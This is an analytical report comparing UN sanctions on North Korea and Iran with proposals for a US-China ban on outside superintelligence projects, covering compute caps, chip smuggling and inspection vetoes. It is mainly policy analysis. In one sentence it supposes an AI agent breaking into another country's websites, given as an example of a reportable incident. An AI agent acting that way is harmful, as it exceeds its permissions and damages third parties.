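North Korea's experience is less unusual when compared with other UN sanctions. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016), a chapter of their book *Targeted Sanctions*, presents work by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international research group. The group split each country's sanctions into episodes because the aims and measures change over time. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* describes a database of 56 episodes, with more than 280 variables on each.

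The researchers judged each episode separately on coercion, constraint and signalling (stigmatizing the target for breaking a norm). They found sanctions effective 10 percent of the time at coercion and 27 percent of the time at constraint or signalling. An older and broader study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, which Lee cites, counted 34 percent of 174 sanctions cases between 1915 and 2000 as at least partly successful. Most of those successes came before the 1970s.

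These rates suggest that the Council should never have expected sanctions alone to make North Korea give up its weapons. They are weaker evidence about whether sanctions delayed the weapons programs. The consortium's definition of constraint includes raising a target's costs and forcing it to change strategy, and North Korea has plainly changed strategy, first by moving its buyers into China and later by stealing cryptocurrency. Sanctions could therefore count as a partial success by this standard even if they did not delay the first intercontinental missile flight.

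### Whether the sanctions came too late or enforcement lapsed

Supporters of sanctions can argue that they were working while the powers enforced them, and that the powers gave up too soon. In 2018 and 2019 China's recorded purchases from North Korea fell to a small fraction of their earlier level, factories shut down, and Kim entered negotiations and asked for sanctions relief. Nuclear tests stopped after September 2017, and missile tests became less frequent. An undated Asan Forum essay, *Sanctions and Nuclear Weapons are Changing North Korea*, written soon after China's tightening reached the trade data, found ambiguous signs that the economy might turn against Kim. Later, smuggling grew, hackers stole more, and Russia began buying North Korean weapons.

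The pause in testing is weaker evidence that sanctions slowed the programs than it looks. Kim had just tested a very powerful bomb and a missile that could reach the United States, so he had less need to test again soon. He also wanted summits with South Korea and the United States, which further tests would have put at risk. North Korea displayed a larger missile, the Hwasong-17, in 2020, so its engineers were probably working on it during the two years when China enforced the bans best.

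The opposing case is that the severe sanctions came too late to stop the program. For almost ten years after the first nuclear test, the Council left North Korea free to sell coal and textiles. A program is probably most vulnerable early on, when its engineers depend on foreign designs and machines. By 2017 North Korea had a working bomb design, its own enrichment plant and experienced buyers in China. Its engineers would keep what they had learned even if that year's trade bans cut the country's income.

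The dates support this view only for the first bombs and intercontinental missiles. Late sanctions could still have been useful, because the size and quality of an arsenal matter too. Better enforcement after 2019 might have left North Korea with fewer warheads or fewer types of missile today. Neither the failure of the early sanctions nor the failure of the Hanoi summit rules this out.

Sanctions have not persuaded North Korea to disarm. They made many of its purchases more expensive and probably caused some delay, but nobody has shown how much. The bans of 2016 and 2017 seriously harmed the civilian economy, but there is no public evidence that they slowed the weapons program.

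Better economic data alone would not settle whether sanctions slowed the programs. *Studying Economic Black Holes* (Haggard, Kim and Lee 2024) reviews six ways of studying a closed economy: satellite images, aid agencies' reports, trade data, prices, refugee surveys and official documents. These can show that a factory closed or that prices rose, but they seldom show whether the missile program got the parts it ordered.

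Records from inside the program would be much more informative. Purchase orders could show what North Korea paid for a particular valve or type of steel before and after each resolution, how long delivery took, and how often it failed. Operating logs from the enrichment plants could show whether centrifuges stood idle for lack of spare parts. Debris from missiles built in different years would also help, since a shift from foreign to North Korean components might reveal which bans had an effect and how soon engineers got around them. Ukrainian investigators have some of that debris, but the purchase orders and logs are in North Korea. In Iraq, American inspectors learned how far the nuclear program had decayed under sanctions only after the 2003 invasion, when they could read its files and question its scientists.

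## Whether UN or American and European sanctions moved Iran to the 2015 deal

North Korea kept expanding its weapons program under sanctions, but Iran agreed in the 2015 deal to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to give up almost all of its enriched uranium. By then American and European sanctions, which went far beyond the UN's, had cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. But Iran did not agree to the deal until the United States stopped demanding an end to all enrichment, so the damage to its economy can't be the whole explanation.

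### Two layers of sanctions

The UN resolutions banned nuclear and missile goods, arms, and dealings with listed people and firms, but left Iran free to sell oil. The United States and the European Union then targeted the oil trade and the banks that handled its payments.

| Date | Imposed by | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | UN | Resolutions 1737, 1747, 1803 and 1929 | Nuclear and missile goods, arms, listed people and firms |
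| July 2010 | United States | Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA) | Foreign banks that served blacklisted Iranians |
| December 2011 | United States | Section 1245 of the yearly defense act | Foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank |
| March 2012 | European Union | Order to the SWIFT network | Iranian banks' international payments |
| July 2012 | European Union | Full oil embargo and tanker insurance ban | Oil sales |

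SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks. It is based in Belgium, so EU law could require it to disconnect the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. Those banks could still move money through middlemen or couriers, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

### How the United States drew in China and India

Congress passed CISADA weeks after the Council adopted resolution 1929. The law relied on correspondent accounts, which foreign banks keep at American banks to make payments in dollars. Under the U.S. Treasury Department's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2010), a foreign bank could lose its accounts if it knowingly helped Iran's weapons programs, served anyone under UN financial sanctions, or did significant business with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The rule applied in any location and currency, so a bank could not protect itself by switching to euros.

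To help enforce the sanctions, American banks had to question foreign banks about their Iranian ties and report the answers when FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, asked them to. According to the Iran Times, the Treasury official David Cohen said most foreign banks whose Iranian business put them at risk quickly dropped it. He had a reason to advertise success, but his claim is plausible because few banks would have given up access to dollars to keep an Iranian customer.

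The defense act signed on 31 December 2011 extended the threat to Iran's oil revenue. The *Conference Report Summary* (2011) from Rep. Adam Smith's office describes penalties for foreign banks that did significant business with Iran's central bank, which received much of the country's oil money. A later version of the U.S. Treasury Department's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* states that the penalty was again the loss or restriction of American accounts.

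Congress also exempted a country's banks for 180 days if the country significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil, and the country could renew the exemption by reducing them further. The law did not define "significantly", which left room to bargain. Japan and ten EU countries received exemptions in March 2012, India, South Korea and Turkey in early June, and China on 28 June, the day the penalties for oil payments took effect. By the spring of 2013, 20 buyers had qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013).

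The exemption made the American demand much easier to accept. China bought about 550,000 barrels a day from Iran in 2011. With a hypothetical cut of one fifth, it would have had to replace 110,000 barrels a day, which other exporters could supply, and its banks would have kept their access to dollars. The United States avoided having to cut off a major Chinese bank, which would have damaged the American economy too. It did penalize the small Bank of Kunlun in July 2012, but Kunlun had little American business to lose and continued to handle Iranian oil money.

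The US Energy Information Administration's *Under sanctions, Iran’s crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015) reports that the EU bought nearly 600,000 barrels a day in 2011 and that Iran's exports had fallen by about 1.3 million barrels a day by 2013. Other buyers therefore account for more than half of the drop.

Some of the Asian reductions were involuntary. European insurers covered about 95 percent of the world's tankers, so the EU's insurance ban also affected ships bound for Asia. Iranian exports fell below 1 million barrels a day in July 2012, according to the EIA's *Iran’s oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013). Exports partly recovered once Japan, South Korea and India offered government guarantees and China and India accepted an Iranian insurer. China had also bought less early in 2012 because of a dispute with Iran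 over contract terms.

Oil purchases in 2014 are better evidence that American pressure mattered. The interim nuclear deal of November 2013 let buyers stop cutting their imports from Iran, and Iran's exports grew by almost 150,000 barrels a day the next year because China and India bought more. Both countries had apparently wanted more Iranian oil than they bought under pressure.

### The damage to Iran's economy

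The table gives EIA estimates, which draw partly on International Energy Agency data.

| Measure | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude exports, million barrels a day | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 (January–September) |
| Crude output, million barrels a day | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 (November) |
| Net oil export revenue | $95 billion | At most $69 billion | Not given |

The 2012 revenue figure assumes that Iran offered no discounts and received all its payments in currency it could spend. Neither was likely, so Iran probably lost more than the $26 billion the table implies. Falling sales volumes caused the loss, since oil prices were nearly the same in both years.

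The rial lost nearly 80 percent of its value against the dollar, with sharp falls in January and October 2012, according to the Arms Control Association. Iranian officials long denied that sanctions were having any effect, then admitted that oil sales had fallen by 40 percent and the revenue they brought home by 45 percent. In *Iran Sanctions*, a report for the US Congress, Katzman (2014) puts inflation at over 50 percent and says the economy shrank by about 5 percent in 2013.

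Sanctions probably did not cause all of that inflation. In 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government had cut energy subsidies and begun paying cash to households, which would have raised prices anyway. Estimates of oil's share of government revenue range from about half to 70 percent. But the loss of oil income was large on any of these estimates, and UN measures alone did not cause it.

### Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium

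Iran's enrichment program grew throughout this period. The table gives rounded figures, with stocks measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Low-enriched uranium | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 150 | None | American only |
| December 2006 | About 330 | Almost none | First UN round |
| Early 2009 | 5,500 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 1,500 kg | Three UN rounds |
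| November 2013 | About 19,000 | About 7,000 kg | UN measures plus US and EU oil and banking sanctions |

The higher figures for early 2009 come from Trita Parsi, an advocate of diplomacy with Iran who wrote *Losing an Enemy* (2017), a history of the nuclear talks. He uses them in his reply to critics in Jervis, Gallucci and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 7*. IAEA inspectors reported the lower figures in February 2009, and Parsi's figures fit the end of that year better. By either set of figures, the program grew many times over under UN sanctions.

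As with North Korea, the import bans may have had some effect despite the growth. Katzman judged that sanctions had slowed the nuclear and missile programs "to some extent" by making foreign technology harder to get. The UN's panel on Iran also reported in 2012 that sanctions were slowing the purchase of some critical items.

The kinds of centrifuge Iran used offer some support for this view. Almost all of its machines in 2013 were IR-1s, an inefficient model based on a Pakistani design. Its better model, the IR-2m, needs carbon fibre and special steel, which the sanctions made harder to buy. Iran had installed about 1,000 IR-2ms by November 2013 but was not yet enriching uranium with them. A shortage of materials or engineering trouble may explain the delay. Iran also left about half of its 19,000 machines idle, either because it lacked parts or because its leaders chose not to provoke an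 attack.

Sabotage makes the effect of the import bans even harder to isolate. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and assassins killed several nuclear scientists. The UN bans probably delayed Iran's nuclear program, but nobody can say whether by a few months or several years.

### Financial pressure

Richard Nephew, who worked on Iran sanctions in the Obama administration, believes the economic pressure was essential. In *The Art of Sanctions*, he describes a contest between the pain a target suffers and its resolve to continue. He advises governments to define the minimum they would accept, find out what the target values, and increase pain where the target is vulnerable. He also says they should keep checking whether its resolve is weakening, tell it how to get the sanctions lifted, and accept that the strategy might fail.

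He compares this work to building a maze around the target. Sanctions close off unwanted routes, such as smuggling, to steer the target toward a settlement. A government that settles must then get the relief it was promised, or neither it nor others will have a reason to make a similar deal.

Iran made concessions as its economy got worse, as we would expect if this explanation is right. It signed the interim deal about a year after the rial's second plunge, while its oil exports were still very low. The final deal reduced the number of centrifuges Iran could use for uranium enrichment to 5,060. Katzman also credits economic pressure, together with the election of President Hassan Rouhani in June 2013. President Obama went further that December, saying in remarks quoted by Jadaliyya that the sanctions had led Iranians to seek a new direction and brought Rouhani to power.

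But Iran had responded to earlier pressure by expanding its program. *Review Essay 40* (Mulder 2018) reports that Nephew thought the pressure peaked in the fall of 2013. Nephew confirmed in the roundtable that officials worried sanctions were losing their value. A 2013 American congressional report, published by USIP, said the sanctions' strategic effects "might be abating" as Iran adjusted. This suggests that the United States also had a reason to settle before its position weakened.

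Mulder adds that Nephew pays too little attention to cyberattacks, assassinations and threats of air strikes. These made the nuclear program more dangerous for Iran in the same years that sanctions made it more costly. They might have encouraged Iran to compromise, or persuaded it that it needed a deterrent. Either way, the timing of the interim deal doesn't show what effect sanctions had on their own.

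### What UN backing added

The UN sanctions may have mattered most by making the American and European sanctions acceptable. When Obama signed CISADA, he said the law built on resolution 1929. It also used the UN's list of sanctioned people and firms. A government that had to freeze their assets under UN rules had little basis to object when the United States penalized a bank for serving them.

UN backing probably helped most in Europe, where governments imposed their own oil embargo and accepted losses from it. They could point to Resolution 1929, in which the Security Council agreed that Iran was defying its demands. This fits Martin's finding that institutional backing helps states cooperate.

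India's government said it recognized only UN sanctions, which did not restrict oil, but it still bought less Iranian oil and obtained an exemption from American sanctions. China also opposed unilateral sanctions while reducing its purchases. The UN resolutions may have made it politically easier for both governments to buy less, but the American threat to their banks explains the cuts more directly.

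The UN process also defined the goal of the pressure. In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Easier Said than Done* (2024), Nephew recalls that the six powers' offers of 2006 and 2008 promised to treat Iran like any other non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty once it had restored confidence in its program. Foreign governments could more easily support harsh measures when they knew what settlement the sanctions were meant to produce. Because all six powers took part in the negotiations, they could also offer to lift the UN, American and European sanctions together.

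### The enrichment concession and the 2013 election

Parsi argues that the United States made the decisive move in early 2013, when Obama's negotiators conditionally offered to accept enrichment on Iranian soil. The first secret meeting between American and Iranian officials, in Oman in July 2012, had failed because Iran would not compromise without that concession. Obama had planned to save it for the end of the talks.

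In an article for the National Iranian American Council, which he founded, Parsi describes three timelines: how long sanctions needed to cripple Iran's economy, how long Iran needed to build up its enrichment program, and how soon Israel might attack. He writes that the White House concluded the enrichment program was moving fastest. A former official told him that the United States was heading toward "some sort of military conflict".

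Parsi supports this with estimates of Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb. He says it fell from twelve months in January 2012 to between eight and twelve weeks a year later. The first figure comes from Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, who said Iran would need about a year to produce a bomb. That takes longer than producing the material, so the comparison exaggerates the fall, though Iran did add thousands of centrifuges that year.

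His claim that the pain of sanctions had begun to wane by early 2013 is also doubtful, because Iran's oil exports were lower in the first nine months of 2013 than in 2012 and its economy was still shrinking. But more pain would have helped Washington only if it had persuaded Iran to stop enriching uranium, and there was no sign that it would.

Parsi's strongest evidence is that Iran had offered to limit its nuclear program before the UN imposed any sanctions. In March 2005 it proposed a cap of 3,000 centrifuges, and Mohammad Javad Zarif, Rouhani's foreign minister, later told Parsi that Iran would have settled for 1,000. Michael Singh, a critic of the deal who reviewed Parsi's book for Jervis and colleagues, agrees that the final terms closely resembled Iran's 2005 proposals.

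Nephew answers that nobody knows whether an agreement in 2005 would have lasted. European officials knew that the Bush administration would reject any enrichment, so they did not pass the offer on, and Washington never tested it. Parsi also cites the May 2010 declaration in which Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send some of its enriched uranium abroad. But Iran was already under three rounds of UN sanctions by then, so this offer can't show what it would have done without them.

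Singh objects that Parsi relies too much on Iranian officials, who have an interest in denying that sanctions worked. Parsi replies that the order of events and the testimony of American officials support his case. Both agree that the United States conceded enrichment before Iran conceded anything equivalent. They disagree about whether Iran would then have accepted tight limits without the economic pressure.

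The concession was also less sudden than Parsi suggests. *Learning from the Past in the Iranian Nuclear Dispute* (2014), published by the Middle East research group MERIP, argues that the six powers implicitly moved away from the Council's demand for full suspension in 2009. In 2012 and the spring of 2013, they asked Iran to stop enriching to 20 percent, hand over its stock of that material and halt work at Fordow, its underground plant. Iran refused. In the interim deal of November 2013, it agreed to stop enriching to 20 percent and to dilute or convert the stock.

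Several things had changed between spring and November. The United States had privately accepted some enrichment, Rouhani had replaced Ahmadinejad, and Iran had gone through another half year of economic hardship. The six powers also offered about $7 billion in relief over six months, little more than a quarter of Iran's minimum loss of oil revenue in 2012. Iran accepted this modest sum either because it badly needed the money or because the right to keep enriching was worth more to it.

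Rouhani's election is not a separate explanation if sanctions helped him win. He had promised to improve Iran's economy and foreign relations, but voters also had domestic reasons to want a change after eight years of Ahmadinejad. The first secret talks took place under Ahmadinejad, so Iran's leadership was willing to talk before Rouhani was elected. His victory probably made it easier to turn those talks into an agreement.

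Most plausibly, Iran agreed to the deal because of both financial pressure and the American concession to accept enrichment. The concession made the deal acceptable to Iran, which already had a strong reason to seek relief from the financial pressure. The UN sanctions helped by establishing an internationally agreed purpose for that pressure. How much each contributed is still uncertain, because nobody tried offering to accept enrichment without heavy sanctions in place.

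### The years after 2018

The United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, which offers a comparison because this time the other powers opposed them. *Iran has Produced and Exported Less Crude Oil Since Sanctions Announcement* (French 2018) reports that Iran's exports of crude and condensate, a light oil, peaked at about 2.7 million barrels a day that June and then fell. In November SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks, although EU law no longer required it.

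EIA's *Iran’s crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020* (2021) reported that Iran's crude output had fallen below 2 million barrels a day by 2020. The pandemic explains some of the fall, but output was already little more than 2 million by the end of 2019, well below the 2.8 million of November 2013. The United States could therefore do severe damage to Iran's oil industry without the Council's backing.

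Washington had more trouble with China. It gave eight buyers of Iranian oil temporary exemptions in November 2018 but ended them in May 2019, after which buyers had to stop completely to comply. India, Japan and South Korea stopped. Chinese purchases fell but later recovered, and by 2023 China was taking about nine tenths of Iran's oil exports. Many of the Chinese buyers were small private refineries that paid in yuan and had little American business to lose, so they were less exposed to American penalties than the large banks and state oil companies that Washington had threatened in 2012.

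Iran expanded its nuclear program again under this pressure, enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. The next table compares the main attempts at an agreement.

| Period | Sanctions | American position on enrichment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | American only | None allowed | Iran offered limits; no deal |
| 2012 | UN, US and EU, including oil | Not yet accepted | No deal |
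| 2013–2015 | UN, US and EU, including oil | Accepted within limits | Interim deal, then JCPOA |
| 2018–2020 | Heavy US sanctions, opposed by the other powers | None allowed | No new deal |
| 2021–2022 | US sanctions, less strictly enforced | Accepted within limits | No return to the JCPOA |

The failure of pressure from 2018 to 2020 supports Parsi's view that it would not make Iran give up enrichment. Former Trump officials argue that the sanctions needed more time. They could point out that more than three years passed between CISADA and the interim deal. But Iran signed that deal only 16 months after the full oil sanctions of 2012 took effect, while those of 2018 had been in force for 26 months when Trump left office in January 2021.

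The comparison can't show what difference the other powers' support made, because too much else had changed. Trump wanted more than Obama had, including concessions on missiles and on Iran's support for armed groups. By then, Iran also knew how to build more advanced centrifuges and had learned to evade oil sanctions.

Iran also had good reason to doubt that any relief would last. The United States withdrew and took back the promised relief after Iran had kept to the limits for more than two years, the mistake Nephew had warned against. The Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War* argues that without a credible way to get sanctions removed, Iran would see them as a weapon of destruction, not as a reason to negotiate.

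This distrust may help explain why President Joe Biden's offer to return to the deal failed in 2021 and 2022. Nephew notes that Iran did not accept the terms apparently offered in August 2022, even though its economy was weak. But the Biden administration enforced the sanctions less vigorously, and growing sales to China reduced Iran's need for relief. Iran therefore had less to gain from a deal than in 2015 and more reason to think that a later American president would break it.

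## What a joint ban on outside AI projects would have to enforce

Under the most detailed proposal for controlling advanced AI, the United States and China would halt their own most dangerous AI projects and jointly prevent anyone else from starting one. This would require more of the leading powers than the sanctions on North Korea and Iran, which never required the Security Council's permanent members to give up their own nuclear weapons.

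### Who proposes what

The idea predates the current talks between the two countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely more on threats than on a treaty. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if any state tried to use it to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, by anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want states to keep rogue actors from getting AI that could serve as a weapon.

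The fullest plan is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by an Executive Council of the United States and China, with a technical body under it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore deny chips to states that stayed out. If a state kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions and visa bans on it,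 and finally disrupt its project. They concede that no government is ready to sign this.

They cite many nuclear precedents, including the 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons and the inspections under the START treaties. They also suggest a model for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

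The comparison below with the sanctions on North Korea and Iran does not come from these proposals. Arms control treaties mostly show how governments check on each other after agreeing to limits. The sanctions are a closer precedent for how great powers respond to a government that refuses such limits.

### What the coalition would control

The table shows the main controls in the MIRI draft. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a training run, and hardware in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that cost about $31,000 in 2025.

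| Item | Proposed rule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Clusters above 16 H100s only in declared facilities; approval for every transfer | Technical body and member states |
| Chip factories | Tracking of each new AI chip from production to installation | Technical body |
| Chipmaking machines | No transfer without American and Chinese consent | Executive Council |
| New training runs | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; prior approval from 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors on site |
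| Existing models | Free use, but no further training above 10^23 FLOP | Technical body and inspectors |
| Researchers | Ban on work that advances toward superintelligence | Member states, through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers |

Each government would have 120 days to find its own clusters and move them into declared facilities. The coalition could not take back open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the draft restricts only large-scale retraining of them. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.

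Inspectors would have no right to enter a country that had not joined the coalition. The coalition would have to depend on spying, export controls and the cooperation of neighbouring states, so its position would resemble the Security Council's toward North Korea.

### Exempting one's own partners

A power that wanted to protect a partner's project could start by disputing whether it was "dangerous". The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. It therefore presumes that any unauthorized training run above the limits is meant to produce superintelligence. This is a sound choice because a quantity is easier to check than a purpose, just as the cap on North Korean coal was easier to check than the "livelihood" exception it replaced. The draft also specifies how to count operations, which avoids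 the kind of dispute over units that undermined the refined oil cap.

But it also allows exemptions. The technical body could permit larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. Each could agree not to object to an exemption for the other's partner in return for the same favour. In resolution 2375, China and Russia both won exemptions for their own ventures. An outsider would find it hard to tell an exempt "medical" model from a banned one if it was large and could also write software, just as it is hard to tell exempt coal from banned coal at the port of Rajin.

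Washington already exempts its own companies from some chip rules. On 16 November 2026 it announced a rule, in force from 19 November, that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts firms headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The exemption is defensible because American officials can supervise American firms more easily, but China could make the same argument for exempting Chinese firms under a joint ban.

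A limit could also weaken without anyone changing it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued despite the research ban, after three years a run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. The director-general could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days if either Washington or Beijing withheld approval. A similar need for agreement has kept the UN from tightening or easing its sanctions on North Korea since 2017.

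### Chips through third countries

North Korea's trading companies had Chinese firms order goods under the Chinese firms' names. American prosecutors describe much the same method in recent cases of AI chip smuggling to China. Courts have yet to decide most of these cases.

The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its senior vice presidents and two other men. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), they allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least $510 million worth of which went on to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the men allegedly showed auditors dummy servers in the company's own boxes while the real ones were already on their way. Super Micro said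 the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating.

Other cases vary in size. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, describes four people accused of sending hundreds of chips through a front company, Janford Realtor. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews five prosecutions and finds relabelled goods, Southeast Asian transit points and companies that looked legitimate.

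Even a small leak of chips could defeat the limits in the MIRI draft. By its figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, so about 390 could do it in a month, and those chips would cost about $12 million. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the 2025 price, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would have bought about 16,000 H100s, or 8,000 if half the money paid for the rest of the servers. In theory, 8,000 could reach the banned level in a day and a half. The case shows how hard the limit would be to police, but it doesn't show that the cargo was dangerous, because the servers may have gone to many different buyers and a model trained at that level would be weaker than the best of 2025.

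Nvidia told Maruccia that building a data center from smuggled chips is extremely difficult, partly because the company refuses to support or repair them. Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Its point is fair for very large sites, but less reassuring for a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

All these chips were going to China, in breach of American rules that China never accepted. The cases are good evidence of how smugglers work and how much one determined government can miss, but they do not show how China would enforce a ban it had agreed to. China's enforcement of the sanctions on North Korea is a better guide. It stopped most of the recorded trade but did much less about smugglers at sea.

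An outside project might not need to smuggle anything, because it could rent chips in another country over the internet. The American rule of November targets Chinese companies that do this. A joint ban would need every country with large data centers to identify those centers' customers, but a front company can rent computing power as easily as order a server.

### Vetoed inspectors

Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea with one veto, and Russia and China kept the revived panel on Iran from starting work. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China similar powers. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. Together they would appoint its director-general, set its budget and approve "challenge inspections" (visits to suspicious sites). The draft requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions, which appear to include these approvals. If so, either country could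 protect a partner's data center from inspectors by withholding its consent.

Scher and colleagues say the council emulates the IAEA's board of governors, but a council of two members, each with a veto, is closer to the UN Security Council. No member of the IAEA's board has a veto, so the board was able to refer Iran to the Security Council over Russian and Chinese opposition.

The draft has a better arrangement for large training runs. A run above 10^22 FLOP may start only after both an American and a Chinese inspector approve it in writing, so a refusal by either inspector stops the project. The negotiators of the Iran deal reversed the veto in a similar way with snapback. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, stopping an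 inspection would take both votes, so either power could force one, though it could also use this right to harass the other's partners.

The draft also leaves the United States and China free to investigate on their own with satellites and spies. Some monitoring would then continue if the technical body stopped functioning, much as it did through the MSMT after the UN panel ended. But as with the MSMT, the accused could dismiss the findings as a rival's propaganda.

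### A patron with something to gain

Russia began breaking the arms embargo on North Korea when it needed shells. AI has no known counterpart because no joint ban exists. Under such a ban, a patron could supply another state with chips or rented computing power in return for a naval base, oil or a useful vote. The recipient would have more to offer if its AI improved the patron's own weapons or cyberattacks.

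Russia is an obvious candidate for such help from China. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the Security Council to join only if the agreement serves their interests. If Russia, Britain or France stayed out, it could veto any UN sanctions against its own AI projects, which North Korea and Iran could not do. The coalition would then have to act outside the UN, through export controls and secondary sanctions.

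American chip policy shows how readily a government trades away such controls. In 2025 the Trump administration loosened its ban on selling Nvidia's lower-tier chips to China in return for a 15 percent commission. That December it said it would allow sales of the more advanced H200, the same day the Justice Department revealed an operation against a chip-smuggling network (The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026)). In November 2026 President Trump suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years. When asked that month about divisions in his administration over China, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

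The United States didn't break an agreement by doing any of this, because the rules were its own. But under a joint ban, the United States and China would both face the same temptations.

China may have few advanced chips to give away for now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it is probably many years behind in making them, although he has a political interest in saying American policy is working. If he is right, an outside project would depend mostly on American-designed chips for some years, and American enforcement would matter more than Chinese enforcement.

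### A penalty that one side calls void

Russia and China say that the UN sanctions restored on Iran in 2025 do not legally exist. Either AI power could likewise deny the legal force of a penalty against its partner. It might claim that the technical body had miscounted a training run, that the accuser had broken the agreement first, or that the council had never properly met. Russia made versions of the last two arguments against the snapback of sanctions on Iran.

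Sabotage, the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, avoids this problem because it takes effect whether or not anyone recognizes it as lawful. But it creates a worse problem if the partner's patron treats an attack on a data center as an act of war. Cutting off chip deliveries is a safer penalty that also works without the other power's consent, provided that power has no chips of its own to send.

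China's reaction to the November chip rule is the nearest real example, though not a close one. Its commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and warned of countermeasures. This reaction resembles Chinese complaints about secondary sanctions more than it resembles the dispute over snapback, because China had never agreed to the chip rule.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

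The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents.

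The United States and China did not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government to AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese government responded only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The difference is harmless while both sides mean the same thing, but a treaty would need one definition.

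They also left open what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. An AI agent breaking into the other country's websites would probably meet that threshold.

Before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi's public remarks were more general, calling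 for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The military pledge extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese site UDN, and its results were still unclear at the start of December. The September announcements commit neither government to limiting its own AI projects or acting against anyone else's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks September's modest results may already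 be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

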